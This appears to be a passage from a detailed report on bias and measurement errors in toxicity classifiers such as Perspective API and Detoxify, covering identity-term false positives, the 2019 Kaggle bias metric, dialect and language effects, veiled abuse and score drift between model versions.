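Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all these terms even in the old version, so TOXICITY@1 almost always scored abuse of gay people above harmless sentences about them. Its scores for both were too high, and a higher threshold for sentences with "gay" would have removed most of the errors.

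The Negative AEG barely changed for "gay". A harmless sentence with the word outscored other harmless sentences 98% of the time before the fix and 97% after it. Scores can fall a lot without changing this gap, because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. If other harmless sentences score 0.1, for example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 leaves it unchanged. Together, the two measures show that scores for harmless "gay" sentences fell below those of most toxic sentences but stayed above those of nearly all other harmless ones. For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", the gap grew.

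The improvement was smaller on real comments. In slides, Vasserman called the template results "real improvement" and the results on real data "mixed". Borkan and colleagues looked separately at comments under 100 characters, because most of the harmless text Jigsaw had added was short. In TOXICITY@1, the scores of short harmless comments about homosexuality almost completely overlapped with those of toxic comments, both about homosexuality and about other subjects. TOXICITY@6 gave the harmless comments lower scores, and results for most other identities improved too. The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths.

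The scoring of short comments about black and Asian people didn't improve. Jigsaw had added no harmless text for either group. The model's bias towards toxicity was among the lowest for Asian people, so there was less to correct, but it was among the highest for black people.

Dixon and colleagues trained one model with added random passages as a control. Jigsaw's comparison has no such control, so other differences between the two versions may explain part of the gain. But the gains appeared mainly for groups where Jigsaw had added text and were absent for two groups that got none, which a general improvement in the model wouldn't produce.

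However, BPSN AUC and Subgroup AUC can rise simply because a classifier is more accurate overall. Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers in several ways on a mixture of human and machine-made labels, and the classifiers ranked in the same order on both metrics as on overall AUC. Negative AEG hardly differed between the classifiers. Averaged over 13 identities, harmless comments about a group scored higher than other harmless comments in 67.7% to 68.2% of pairs, depending on the training method.

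Some of that difference may be legitimate. A comment that two in five raters found toxic counts as non-toxic at a threshold of 0.5, and such borderline comments are probably more common when people argue about religion or sexuality. A classifier should score them higher than clearly harmless comments. The templates avoid this problem because every term appears in the same sentences.

### Why better ranking can leave the labels wrong

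Suppose a fix changes one score in the eight-comment example, lowering the harmless comment at 0.7 to 0.55. The comment now scores below both toxic background comments, so BPSN AUC rises from 0.75 to a perfect 1, but the Negative AEG stays at its maximum. A researcher who uses a threshold of 0.5 by habit would still label the comment toxic, and the false positive rate would still be 50% for the group and zero for everyone else. Only a threshold between 0.55 and 0.6 would label all eight comments correctly.

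Borkan and colleagues prove that an Average Equality Gap of zero guarantees equal rates at some threshold, but not at which one. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows that AUC-based comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In its example, a bank's credit score ranks reliable borrowers from two groups above bad borrowers equally often. But at a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. The two rates are equal only at 0.72.

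Surana's experiment shows the same thing for toxicity. Surana retrained the classifier with extra weight on comments from rare combinations of identity and label. BPSN AUC rose for all eight identities, from 0.780 to 0.884 for comments that mention white people and from 0.764 to 0.822 for those that mention black people. But at a threshold of 0.5, the gap between each group's error rate and the background's grew from 19.9 to 21.7 percentage points for white people and from 16.7 to 22.8 for black people. It shrank for gay and lesbian people, from 16.5 to 12.6. The increases may be chance, because the test set has only 276 comments in the "white" group and 146 in the "black" group, but the large gains in ranking clearly didn't make error rates equal.

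The average score of harmless comments that mention white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share of them that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. For example, the score of "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Most of the harmless comments scored lower and a minority scored much higher, which improves the ranking on balance but makes the remaining errors worse. Choosing a separate threshold for each group didn't help much. With the original classifier, it reduced the difference for white people by only 0.2 points.

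Perspective's own scores also stayed shifted for some groups. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, report scores of 0.74 for "You are a Tamilian!" and 0.17 for "You are a Californian!". They also replaced "person" in 33 template sentences with words that were common in toxic tweets from seven countries. One cluster of words, including "Muslim" and "feminist", raised the score most when the original sentence scored in the middle of the range. For a researcher who labels at 0.5, even a moderate increase there can change the label. Raters in India judged the words in this cluster no more offensive than words that hardly affected the score.

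*Lost in Moderation* found that words such as "gay", "jews" and "disabled" contributed heavily to false positives across the commercial moderation services it audited. It also found that Perspective made fewer of these errors on neutral, descriptive sentences than the other services did.

### The metric of the 2019 competition

Jigsaw made the new AUCs part of the scoring for its second Kaggle competition, which used the Civil Comments data. More than 3,000 teams took part. A competition needs a single number to rank its entries, so Jigsaw had to combine the measures again:

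score = ¼ × [overall AUC + M(Subgroup AUC) + M(BPSN AUC) + M(BNSP AUC)]

M(m) = [(m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) ÷ 9]^(−1/5)

Here m₁ to m₉ are the values of one measure for nine identities: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. *MAFIA* (2024) gives the general form of the formula, and *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) gives the exponent of −5. The four equal weights and the list of identities are in the scoring code of mlebench, OpenAI's collection of past Kaggle competitions for testing AI systems.

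M is a generalised mean, and its negative exponent pulls it towards the lowest values. If eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but M is 0.83. A team therefore gains more by improving the lowest-scoring group than by improving the others. Each group also contributes one value to the mean, however many comments mention it. *MAFIA* lists 1,519 test comments that mention black people and 5,155 that mention women.

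A team that maximises this score may still leave much of the bias in place. The formula omits the Average Equality Gaps, so a classifier can score every harmless comment about Muslims higher than other harmless comments without penalty, provided that toxic comments score higher still. It also omits every group outside the nine, including transgender people and people with physical disabilities. Raters labelled mentions of these groups, but errors on those comments affect the score only slightly, through the overall AUC.

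The competition score also doesn't depend on a threshold. If a team replaced each of its classifier's scores with its square root, the comments would stay in the same order, so the AUCs and the competition score would not change. But a harmless comment that scored 0.3 would now score 0.55, and a researcher who uses a threshold of 0.5 would label it toxic.

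## What Detoxify's "unbiased" model corrects and what it does not

Unitary built Detoxify's "unbiased" model for the 2019 competition's task. The name describes the competition's aim rather than a test result.

In all three Detoxify models, a final layer turns the network's output into several scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of toxicity. Training on Jigsaw's comments adjusts the whole network, not just this layer. In the table below, the network sizes come from *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a comparison of 13 moderation models, and the outputs and scores come from Unitary's documentation.

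| Detoxify model | Parameters | Outputs | Competition score | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 110 million | Toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack | 98.64 | 98.86 |
| unbiased | 120 million | The same six and sexually explicit content | 93.74 | 94.73 |
| multilingual | 280 million | The same seven | 92.11 | 95.36 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable. The first is an average AUC over six outputs, the second is the 2019 competition's combination of overall AUC and group AUCs, and the third is an AUC on comments in six languages other than English. The "original" model's higher number therefore doesn't mean it is more accurate. Within each row, the best entry had the advantage of averaging several networks, while Detoxify uses one.

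### How the "unbiased" model learns

Unitary adapted its training method from the competition's second-placed entry. During training, the network predicts which identities a comment mentions as well as how toxic it is. The penalty for a comment has two parts:

total penalty = *v* × toxicity penalty + identity penalty

The weight *v* is larger when a comment has identity labels, so training penalizes the same mistake more heavily on a comment about gay people than on one about parking. Suppose the network gives a harmless comment a toxicity score of 0.8. The ordinary penalty is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If *v* were 2 for comments with identity labels (an invented value), the penalty would be 3.22, and training would push the score down twice as strongly.

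The identity penalty is large when the network fails to identify which groups a comment mentions. It is meant to make the network predict "mentions gay people" and "is toxic" separately, but the network can still use one to predict the other. For example, the identity penalty is zero when the network correctly identifies a mention of gay people with certainty, even if it also gives the comment a toxicity score of 0.8.

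The weighting may not remove the association either. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of comments about homosexuality are toxic, and equal extra weight for the toxic and harmless ones would leave that share unchanged. If nothing else in such a comment indicates whether it is toxic, the score that minimizes the expected penalty is then 0.284, compared with 0.08 for an average comment. If the harmless ones got 1.5 times the weight of the toxic ones, that score would fall to 0.21. Unitary's description of the method doesn't give the weights.

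Both scores are below the usual threshold of 0.5, so either would give the comment the correct label. In the Wikipedia comments used to train the "original" model, 58% of those containing the word "gay" were toxic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the newer comments rather than the loss. But Unitary's 2021 retraining added the Wikipedia comments, which partly restored that pattern.

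The loss covers the nine identities in the competition's metric, because Unitary included only those with more than 500 examples in the test set. The network is also trained on comments about other groups, such as deaf or transgender people, but it has no identity output for them.

### What a score of 93.74 means

A score of 93.74 doesn't mean that the model labels 93.74% of comments correctly, or that it is 93.74% free of bias. A quarter of it is the overall AUC, and the other three quarters are the group measures. Desert Ant Labs' *Toxic*, the 2026 model card of a competing classifier, gives a rough way to separate them. It reports that the "unbiased" model has an AUC of 0.978 for abusive language on 97,320 Civil Comments entries. If the model's overall AUC for toxicity is about the same, the three group measures must average about 0.92:

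(4 × 0.9374 − 0.978) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.924

The model would then score a harmless comment as more toxic than a toxic one in about 2% of all such pairs, but in about 8% of the pairs that the group measures compare. This estimate is crude because the formula for each group measure gives extra weight to the groups on which the model performs worst. It still shows that a model can come within one point of the winning score and rank comments about particular groups much less reliably than comments in general.

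The 2021 retraining raised the score only from 93.64 to 93.74. Neither number shows which groups gained or lost.

### Insulting words, whatever the intent

Unitary reports a different error, which the identity loss doesn't address. Detoxify is likely to classify a comment as toxic if it contains a swear word or an insult, even when the author is joking or being self-deprecating. For example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%.

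Unitary doesn't name the model that produced these two scores. A February 2021 Scientific American article by Unitary's staff gives the same example, also without naming the model. Unitary's post says the problem occurs "even in the unbiased model", so the error isn't limited to the "original" one, but this doesn't establish which model produced the two scores. The scores also predate the retraining of the "unbiased" and multilingual models, so the current versions may give different ones.

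The odds of toxicity rise from about 1 in 2,000 to 332 to 1, a factor of about 660,000. In the simplified calculation for "gay", the word multiplied the odds by only 13. For "stupid" to have this effect as independent evidence, it would have to be 660,000 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. That can't be true of a word people also use about essays, printers and their own mistakes, so the score is not a believable probability. Even raising the threshold to 0.99 would not change the sentence's toxic label.

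Detoxify can give a high score to text that contains no rude words. Unitary reports a score of 91.41% for "Women are not as smart as men". But a researcher who uses Detoxify to label casual writing should expect false positives wherever people swear or complain, whether or not they mention a group.

### Independent tests of the released models

Few researchers have tested the "original" and "unbiased" models separately on text about identities. Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) did so for disability in *Automated Ableism*. They collected Reddit and Twitter posts that contained "disability" or "disabled". They then replaced these words with common words for disabled people (such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic"), clinical terms (such as "hearing loss") or words for people without disabilities.

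They also wrote ten sentence templates, including "I have a ... friend" and "My ... neighbour has a butterfly garden", and measured how much higher the score was when a group was named in the blank than in sentences that named no group.

| Detoxify model | Average score of posts with common disability terms | Average score of posts with terms for non-disabled people | Average rise in template sentences with common disability terms |
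|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| unbiased | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

On real posts, the disability terms raised the "unbiased" model's scores about half as much as the "original" model's, but its average score for posts with those terms was still four times its average for posts about non-disabled people. In the templates, the terms raised the "unbiased" model's scores more than the "original" model's. Clinical terms had little effect on either model's scores, perhaps because people rarely use "hearing loss" as an insult but often use "blind" and "deaf" in insults. One of the common terms, "mentally handicapped", is itself offensive to many readers, so some of the increase may be justified.

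The template result is the weaker of the two because rewording templates can greatly change the measured bias. *Quantifying Social Biases*, by Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, tested toxicity classification with a RoBERTa model trained on Wikipedia comments. Detoxify's "unbiased" model also starts from RoBERTa. Rewording five of Jigsaw's templates in 43 ways lowered the false positive equality difference by 25% and raised the false negative equality difference by 127%. With changes that large, another set of ten disability templates could easily reverse the order of 0.06 and 0.10.

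A larger and more recent test gives the "unbiased" model no advantage at all. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, asked six language models to write positive, neutral and negative texts about 34 identity groups. Three researchers judged the results, which gave 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts. The paper reports precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. Together with the size of each class, these determine the error rates:

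| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify original | 0.724 | 0.858 | 28% | 14% |
| Detoxify unbiased | 0.691 | 0.760 | 29% | 24% |
| Perspective | 0.774 | 0.867 | 22% | 13% |

The "unbiased" model flagged as many harmless texts in this test as the "original" one and missed many more hateful ones, even though nearly every text is about an identity group and the model was trained to handle such mentions. It also did worse than the "original" model on comments that people had written on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

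Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, so Jigsaw's raters might have called some of the harmless texts toxic because they contain swear words. Swear words appear in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, for example to praise a group emphatically, and both Detoxify models did worst on GPT-4's texts. Some of the false positives are therefore probably the "stupid essay" error rather than reactions to identity terms.

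The texts also come from older language models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and Kolbe, 2026) repeated parts of the study and found that newer models have safeguards against generating such material.

*HateCheck* (2020) was designed to expose reactions to keywords. It contrasts hateful sentences with harmless ones that use similar words, such as replies that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Bassani and Sanchez ran all three Detoxify models on its 3,728 sentences and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

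| Detoxify model | F1 on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| original | 0.757 |
| unbiased | 0.761 |
| multilingual | 0.803 |

Because 69% of the sentences are hateful, a program that called every sentence hateful would have a precision of 0.69, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, which is higher than all three of these scores. The difference between the "original" and "unbiased" models is negligible. It is also below 0.02 on two other hate-speech datasets in the same benchmark, DynaHate, where the "unbiased" model is slightly better, and ToxiGen, where it is slightly worse.

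F1 doesn't count the harmless sentences that a model classifies correctly, so a model can have a high F1 despite a high false positive rate. For the multilingual model, Desert Ant Labs reports a *macro-F1* of 0.642 on the English version of HateCheck. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones, so if the first is 0.803, the second must be about 0.48. Since 69% of the sentences are hateful, these two values imply that the model flags about 58% of the harmless sentences and catches about 85% of the hateful ones.

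The calculation assumes that both teams ran the model the same way. Some of the 58% would count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition, because HateCheck labels abuse of people outside protected groups as non-hateful.

No one seems to have published a macro-F1 score on HateCheck for the "original" or "unbiased" model, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. Jigsaw published false positive rates for individual identity terms for Perspective, but no one seems to have done so for the current "unbiased" model.

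### Which Detoxify did a paper use?

If a paper names only "Detoxify", readers can't tell which Detoxify model produced the labels. In the disability study, the "original" model's average toxicity score for posts with common disability terms was just below 0.5, and the "unbiased" model's was half that. Individual scores vary around these averages, so at a threshold of 0.5 the "original" model probably labels many posts toxic that the "unbiased" model labels non-toxic. A probe trained on one model's labels would learn from different false positives than a probe trained on the other's.

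Some papers give enough detail to narrow down which Detoxify model they used. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes its Detoxify model as based on RoBERTa and trained on data from several Jigsaw competitions. This rules out the "original" model, which is based on BERT. It fits the "unbiased" model since its 2021 retraining, but it could also describe the multilingual model, which uses a version of RoBERTa.

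Other names are misleading. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report the two models separately but call both "Toxic-BERT", although the "unbiased" one isn't based on BERT. Unitary uses "toxic_bert" as the download name of the "original" model only. The library also has smaller versions of the "original" and "unbiased" models, which are separate classifiers built on ALBERT, a more compact network.

"Detoxify unbiased" can refer to two versions of the model, one from before its retraining and one from after. Unitary's Hugging Face page for the model still lists the earlier version's score, 93.64, so the copy there may be that version, which was trained only on Civil Comments.

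A paper that uses Detoxify needs to say which output it used. Shen and colleagues say Detoxify detects hateful comments that target someone because of their identity. That is how Jigsaw describes an identity attack, so their error rates may be for the identity-attack output and not the toxicity score. The same model that gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.70% might well give it a low identity-attack score, which would be correct because the sentence attacks no identity.

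## Errors with dialect, reclaimed words, other languages and veiled abuse

In December 2018, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in the African-American English dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports both scores, along with 7% for "What's up, bro!" and 90% for an equivalent greeting that contains a reclaimed racial slur.

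Swear words raise scores in any dialect, just as the insult did in the "stupid essay" example. The people who label the training data can also misjudge dialect, which adds a second source of error.

### African-American English

Sap and colleagues also scored several collections of tweets with Perspective. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The correlation between toxicity scores and African-American English was 0.31 and 0.45 in two datasets built for research on hate speech and abuse, but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets.

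Much of this difference probably comes from how researchers collected the tweets. The first dataset began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and some of those terms are harmless in African-American English. Tweets in the dialect therefore often entered the dataset because they contained a word that Perspective scores as highly toxic. In the random sample, dialect accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in scores, so the average tweet in the dialect gets nearly the same score as any other. The error is large only for tweets with the kinds of words that keyword searches look for.

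The human labels in the two research datasets followed dialect as well, with correlations of 0.42 for "offensive" in one and 0.35 for "abusive" in the other. When Sap and colleagues trained their own classifier on the first dataset, it wrongly marked 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was *higher* on African-American English, at 94% against 88%. Both can be true only if raters had labelled at least 88% of the tweets in the dialect offensive, which left few non-offensive ones to get wrong. (These error rates are for the researchers' classifier, not for Perspective.)

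They then tested whether raters' instructions affect the labels. Three groups of crowd-workers judged the same 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the text, the second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African-American English could offend anyone, raters in the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% in the group shown the dialect and 30.1% in the group shown the race.

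This is good evidence that instructions change labels, but weaker evidence about which labels are right. The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some workers may have just followed that guidance. About three quarters of the workers were white.

Jigsaw's raters also judged comments without information about the author. If that skewed their labels in the same way, Jigsaw's remedy for identity terms wouldn't work for dialect. The remedy added harmless text to a dataset whose labels were mostly correct, but adding tweets in African-American English, labelled under the same instructions, would add more wrong labels.

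### Reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Drag performers often trade insults as a form of friendliness. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguists' work on this "mock impoliteness", which helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. A friendly insult can use exactly the same words as a real attack, and only the relationship between the speakers distinguishes them. Perspective scores the text alone, so it can't tell the two apart, and a rater who reads a single comment without the conversation often can't either.

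Counterspeech causes a similar problem when it repeats the abuse it opposes. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from one day in September 2022, then examined the harmless tweets that classifiers scored highest. Many mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. They used the best classifier for each of 12 languages and countries, which was Perspective in ten cases.

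*Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial services, estimated how often each kind of false positive occurs. In July and August 2024 the researchers measured how much each word contributed to a wrong score, then read a sample of the errors and assigned causes. For Perspective, nearly all the false positives came from HateXplain, a dataset of short posts.

| Type of harmless text that Perspective flagged | Share of sampled false positives |
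|---|---|
| Contains a slur | 23% |
| Describes a group | 16% |
| Counterspeech | 9% |
| Contains profanity | 6% |
| Neutral mention of an identity | 6% |
| Dialect | 5% |
| Negated statement | 5% |

The researchers had a separate category for reclaimed language, which included 10% of the errors made by OpenAI's service and none of Perspective's. Perspective may still make errors on reclaimed slurs. A slur in a short post with no context is hard to classify as reclaimed, so the researchers may have counted some of these errors in the first row.

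### German text scored too high

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scored German text higher than text in other languages, regardless of topic. Their first comparison used 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, and their second used tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which they also machine-translated into English.

| Text | Scored | Median toxicity score |
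|---|---|---|
| Tweets from German-speaking countries | September 2022 | 0.075 |
| Tweets from the other countries | September 2022 | 0.023 |
| German tweets about vaccines | September–December 2023 | 0.132 |
| The same tweets in English | September–December 2023 | 0.012 |
| Italian tweets about vaccines | September–December 2023 | 0.026 |

All these medians are far below 0.5, so most German tweets would still be labeled non-toxic, and the effect on labels comes from the minority with high scores. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator who removed everything above a threshold would typically remove about four times more tweets in German than in English translation. At a threshold of 0.7, the difference was tenfold.

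The English scores probably weren't lower because machine translation softened swear words, since Italian tweets kept almost the same scores when the same program translated them into English. The researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and again the German versions scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher, so the cause can't be that German Twitter users are ruder.

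More than 10% of the German scores took one of just ten values, identical to eight decimal places, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. This suggests a fault in the model. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but they ruled out umlauts and found no particular words that triggered the repeated values.

They also report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between its German and English scores, and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. That conclusion is less secure because most of the English scores are close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the German score and the two would correlate strongly in any case.

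### Hindi insults scored too low

Perspective makes the opposite error with abusive words that were rare in its training data, scoring them too low. Ghosh and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, report a score of 0.10 for "Madarchod, let it go!" and 0.97 for "Motherfucker, let it go!", which means the same. A sentence with "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, scored 0.18, but it scored 0.71 when "prostitutes in the press" replaced the slur. At a threshold of 0.5, the two sentences in each pair would get opposite labels. The scores date from April 2021 or earlier.

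In the template test, "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party, hardly changed the scores. Other slurs raised them only a little, although raters in India found those words offensive. The method probably underestimates how many such words there are. It picked out words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective already scored as toxic, so it would miss a slur that usually appears without any abuse that Perspective recognises.

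These are Hindi or Indian English words in otherwise English sentences, so the result doesn't mean that Perspective was poor at Hindi as a whole. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) tested Perspective on Hindi in December 2021, at a threshold of 0.5, and found it more accurate than the two other models on both hateful and harmless text.

### Abuse without abusive words

A sentence can be hateful without a slur or a swear word. ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of such material, includes the claim that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. *Lost in Moderation* ran Perspective on ToxiGen and three other datasets between March and July 2024. Half the texts in each dataset were hateful.

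| Dataset | Type of abuse | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Open, in longer comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Open, in short posts | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Veiled, written by people | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Veiled, partly machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and more than half of those in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In a sample of its misses, 24% were implicit hate, and another 8% referred to the target group indirectly. Pleasant words also lowered scores, and "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among the words that contributed most to the misses on ToxiGen. People can also use code words to lower scores deliberately. Nogara and colleagues cite a study in which well-known antisemitic code words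 substantially lowered Perspective's scores.

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which resembles its own training data. Its AUC there matches the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports in its documentation, so Jigsaw's figures are weak evidence of how Perspective performs on other kinds of text.

The threshold partly explains the ToxiGen result. The AUC of 0.83 is fairly high, but most of the hateful texts scored too low to count as toxic. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag harmless sentences with identity terms that now score just below 0.5.

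These numbers are a less exact test of toxicity labels for two reasons. The researchers chose the Perspective attributes that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them, so the results aren't for the toxicity score alone. The datasets also label hate rather than toxicity, as HateBench does, so some of the "harmless" posts in HateXplain may be toxic. This difference in labels can't explain the missed hate. Amazon's service detected veiled abuse better than Perspective did, missing 25% of the hateful texts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus and flagging 13% of the harmless ones, both lower rates than Perspective's.

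### What happens to the labels

Suppose a researcher labels 10,000 texts with Perspective. Of these, 500 are openly abusive, 500 contain veiled abuse and 9,000 are harmless. If Perspective makes errors at the Civil Comments rates for the open abuse and harmless text, and at the ToxiGen rate for the veiled abuse, the labels come out like this:

| Text | Labelled toxic | Labelled non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
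| Openly abusive | 396 | 104 |
| Veiled abuse | 123 | 377 |
| Harmless | 297 | 8,703 |

Veiled abuse makes up half of all the abuse but only 15% of the texts labelled toxic. More than a third of the texts labelled toxic are harmless, and if these resemble the sampled errors, many contain a slur, a swear word or the name of a group. The texts labelled toxic therefore have vocabulary in common more than anything else.

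The non-toxic class has the opposite problem, because about 4% of it is veiled abuse. A researcher who checks 50 random texts from this class would find only about two examples. But three out of four texts with veiled abuse are labeled non-toxic, so a model trained on these labels is more likely to learn to treat such texts as acceptable than as toxic.

The two kinds of error can also distort comparisons between language models. If one model swears without insulting anyone and another writes polite bigotry, Perspective could easily rate the second as safer.

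### How Perspective compares with other classifiers

Many of the alternatives to Perspective are worse. Tonneau and colleagues compared its identity-attack score with two general language models and the most popular open hate-speech classifiers for each language. They scored each by *average precision*, roughly the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The tests appear to date from around August 2024, when they chose the other models.

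| Tweets | Perspective | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| India | 42.9% | 13.4% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |

Perspective ranked first in 10 of the 12 samples, all except German and Nigeria. The researchers attribute this to Jigsaw's focus on performing well on real, unfamiliar text, whereas academic classifiers are often trained on narrow datasets. The differences between classifiers in English and German are too small to matter. Only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful.

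Hateful tweets are so rare that even the better scores look low. They made up 0.4% of the English sample, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.4%. Perspective's 10.1% is about 25 times higher. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. These counted as errors, but many would be correct in a test of toxicity.

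Jigsaw has also been more open about Perspective's faults than its competitors have about theirs. Its staff reported the identity-term errors and the mixed results of the fix. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective's documentation gave more information about training data, thresholds and limitations than the other four services' did, and that Jigsaw advised against moderation without human oversight. But the documentation didn't identify the model version, so readers can date these results only by when the researchers ran their tests.

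### When people disagree about what is toxic

Some errors in these studies are disagreements between people about what counts as hateful. *Lost in Moderation* rechecked a sample of Perspective's false positives and found 13% hateful after all and another 11% unclear. Of the hateful texts Perspective had supposedly missed, it found 11% not hateful and 12% unclear. Roughly a quarter of the errors in each direction were therefore open to dispute.

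Raters' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sap and colleagues found that raters who saw only the text called a tweet in African-American English offensive "to you" in 27% of answers, but said it could offend "anyone" in 43%. Jigsaw asked its raters whether a comment was likely to make someone leave a discussion, without specifying who.

Detailed instructions reduce disagreement between raters but don't eliminate it. Tonneau and colleagues trained their raters on long guidelines until they agreed well, and all three raters then gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets. But most tweets are easy to label. Only 0.7% were hateful on average, so split votes were about nine times as common as hateful tweets. Classifiers were also more likely to miss the hateful tweets that raters had disagreed on.

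This disagreement limits how well any toxicity label can match individual raters' judgments. If a share *q* of raters find a text toxic, two randomly chosen raters agree about it with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. If every tweet were equally contentious and the answers were yes or no, the majority would be about 86% of raters, because 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. Even a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would then agree with a randomly chosen worker only about 86% of the time. If some tweets are more contentious than others, the limit is lower.

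More raters make the majority's answer more certain, but that answer can still be wrong for some people. If one rater in ten understands a dialect and the other nine misread it in the same way, a larger panel will produce the wrong label more reliably.

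## How Perspective's scores changed between versions

A program that uses Perspective sends each text to a fixed web address, where Jigsaw's current model scores it from 0 to 1. Jigsaw can replace the model without breaking the program, but the same text may then get a very different score. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) reports that "Are you developing an IoT product" scored 0.78 in 2020 and 0.02 in February 2023. A change in a text's score caused by a change in the classifier is called *score drift*.

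Hartmann and colleagues found no public identifier for Perspective's model, so a user can't tell which version produced a score. The address they used in 2026 contains the label "v1alpha1", but this describes the format of requests. Jigsaw announces some changes in a Google group, where it has also said that it can't notify users of every update and that scores may change without an announcement.

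### What Jigsaw changed

Jigsaw planned from the start to keep changing the model. Google's 2017 launch announcement said that scoring could improve with new examples and with corrections from users. By 2022, much of the new training data came from comments that clients had sent to Perspective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 38 million records, mostly English. Jigsaw translated clients' comments into several languages and had people label them. Clients could opt out of storage by setting a flag in each request. Without the flag, a sentence that someone submitted to expose a bias could have ended up in the training data of a later version.

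The known dates leave long gaps:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February 2017 | Jigsaw launches Perspective |
| By 2019 | Jigsaw trains TOXICITY@6 to reduce the identity-term false positives of TOXICITY@1 |
| Before September 2020 | Researchers score the sentences of *RealToxicityPrompts* |
| 9 December 2021 | Jigsaw adds ten languages, using a new multilingual model |
| February 2022 | Lees and colleagues describe the model and plan to move the other languages to it |
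| February 2023 | Pozzobon and colleagues score *RealToxicityPrompts* again |
| February 2026 | Jigsaw stops taking requests for access and for larger quotas |
| May to August 2026 | Hartmann and colleagues score 77 datasets for their archive |
| 31 December 2026 | Last day of service |

English kept its existing model in the December 2021 launch. Jigsaw's research page later says that Perspective uses the new model, but gives no date or language. The date of the English switch, which matters most for research, therefore seems to be unpublished.

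### The character-level model

Jigsaw previously trained separate models for individual languages. The new model handles all its languages together and reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position, it takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It then halves the sequence's length and passes it to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Training sets the weights, so the model learns how to group characters and doesn't need a fixed list of words or word pieces.

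This helps with disguised spelling. Lees and colleagues replaced random letters in Civil Comments with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". On the original comments, the old and new Perspective models and two other networks performed about equally well. When the researchers replaced at least a tenth of the letters, the new model always had the highest AUC.

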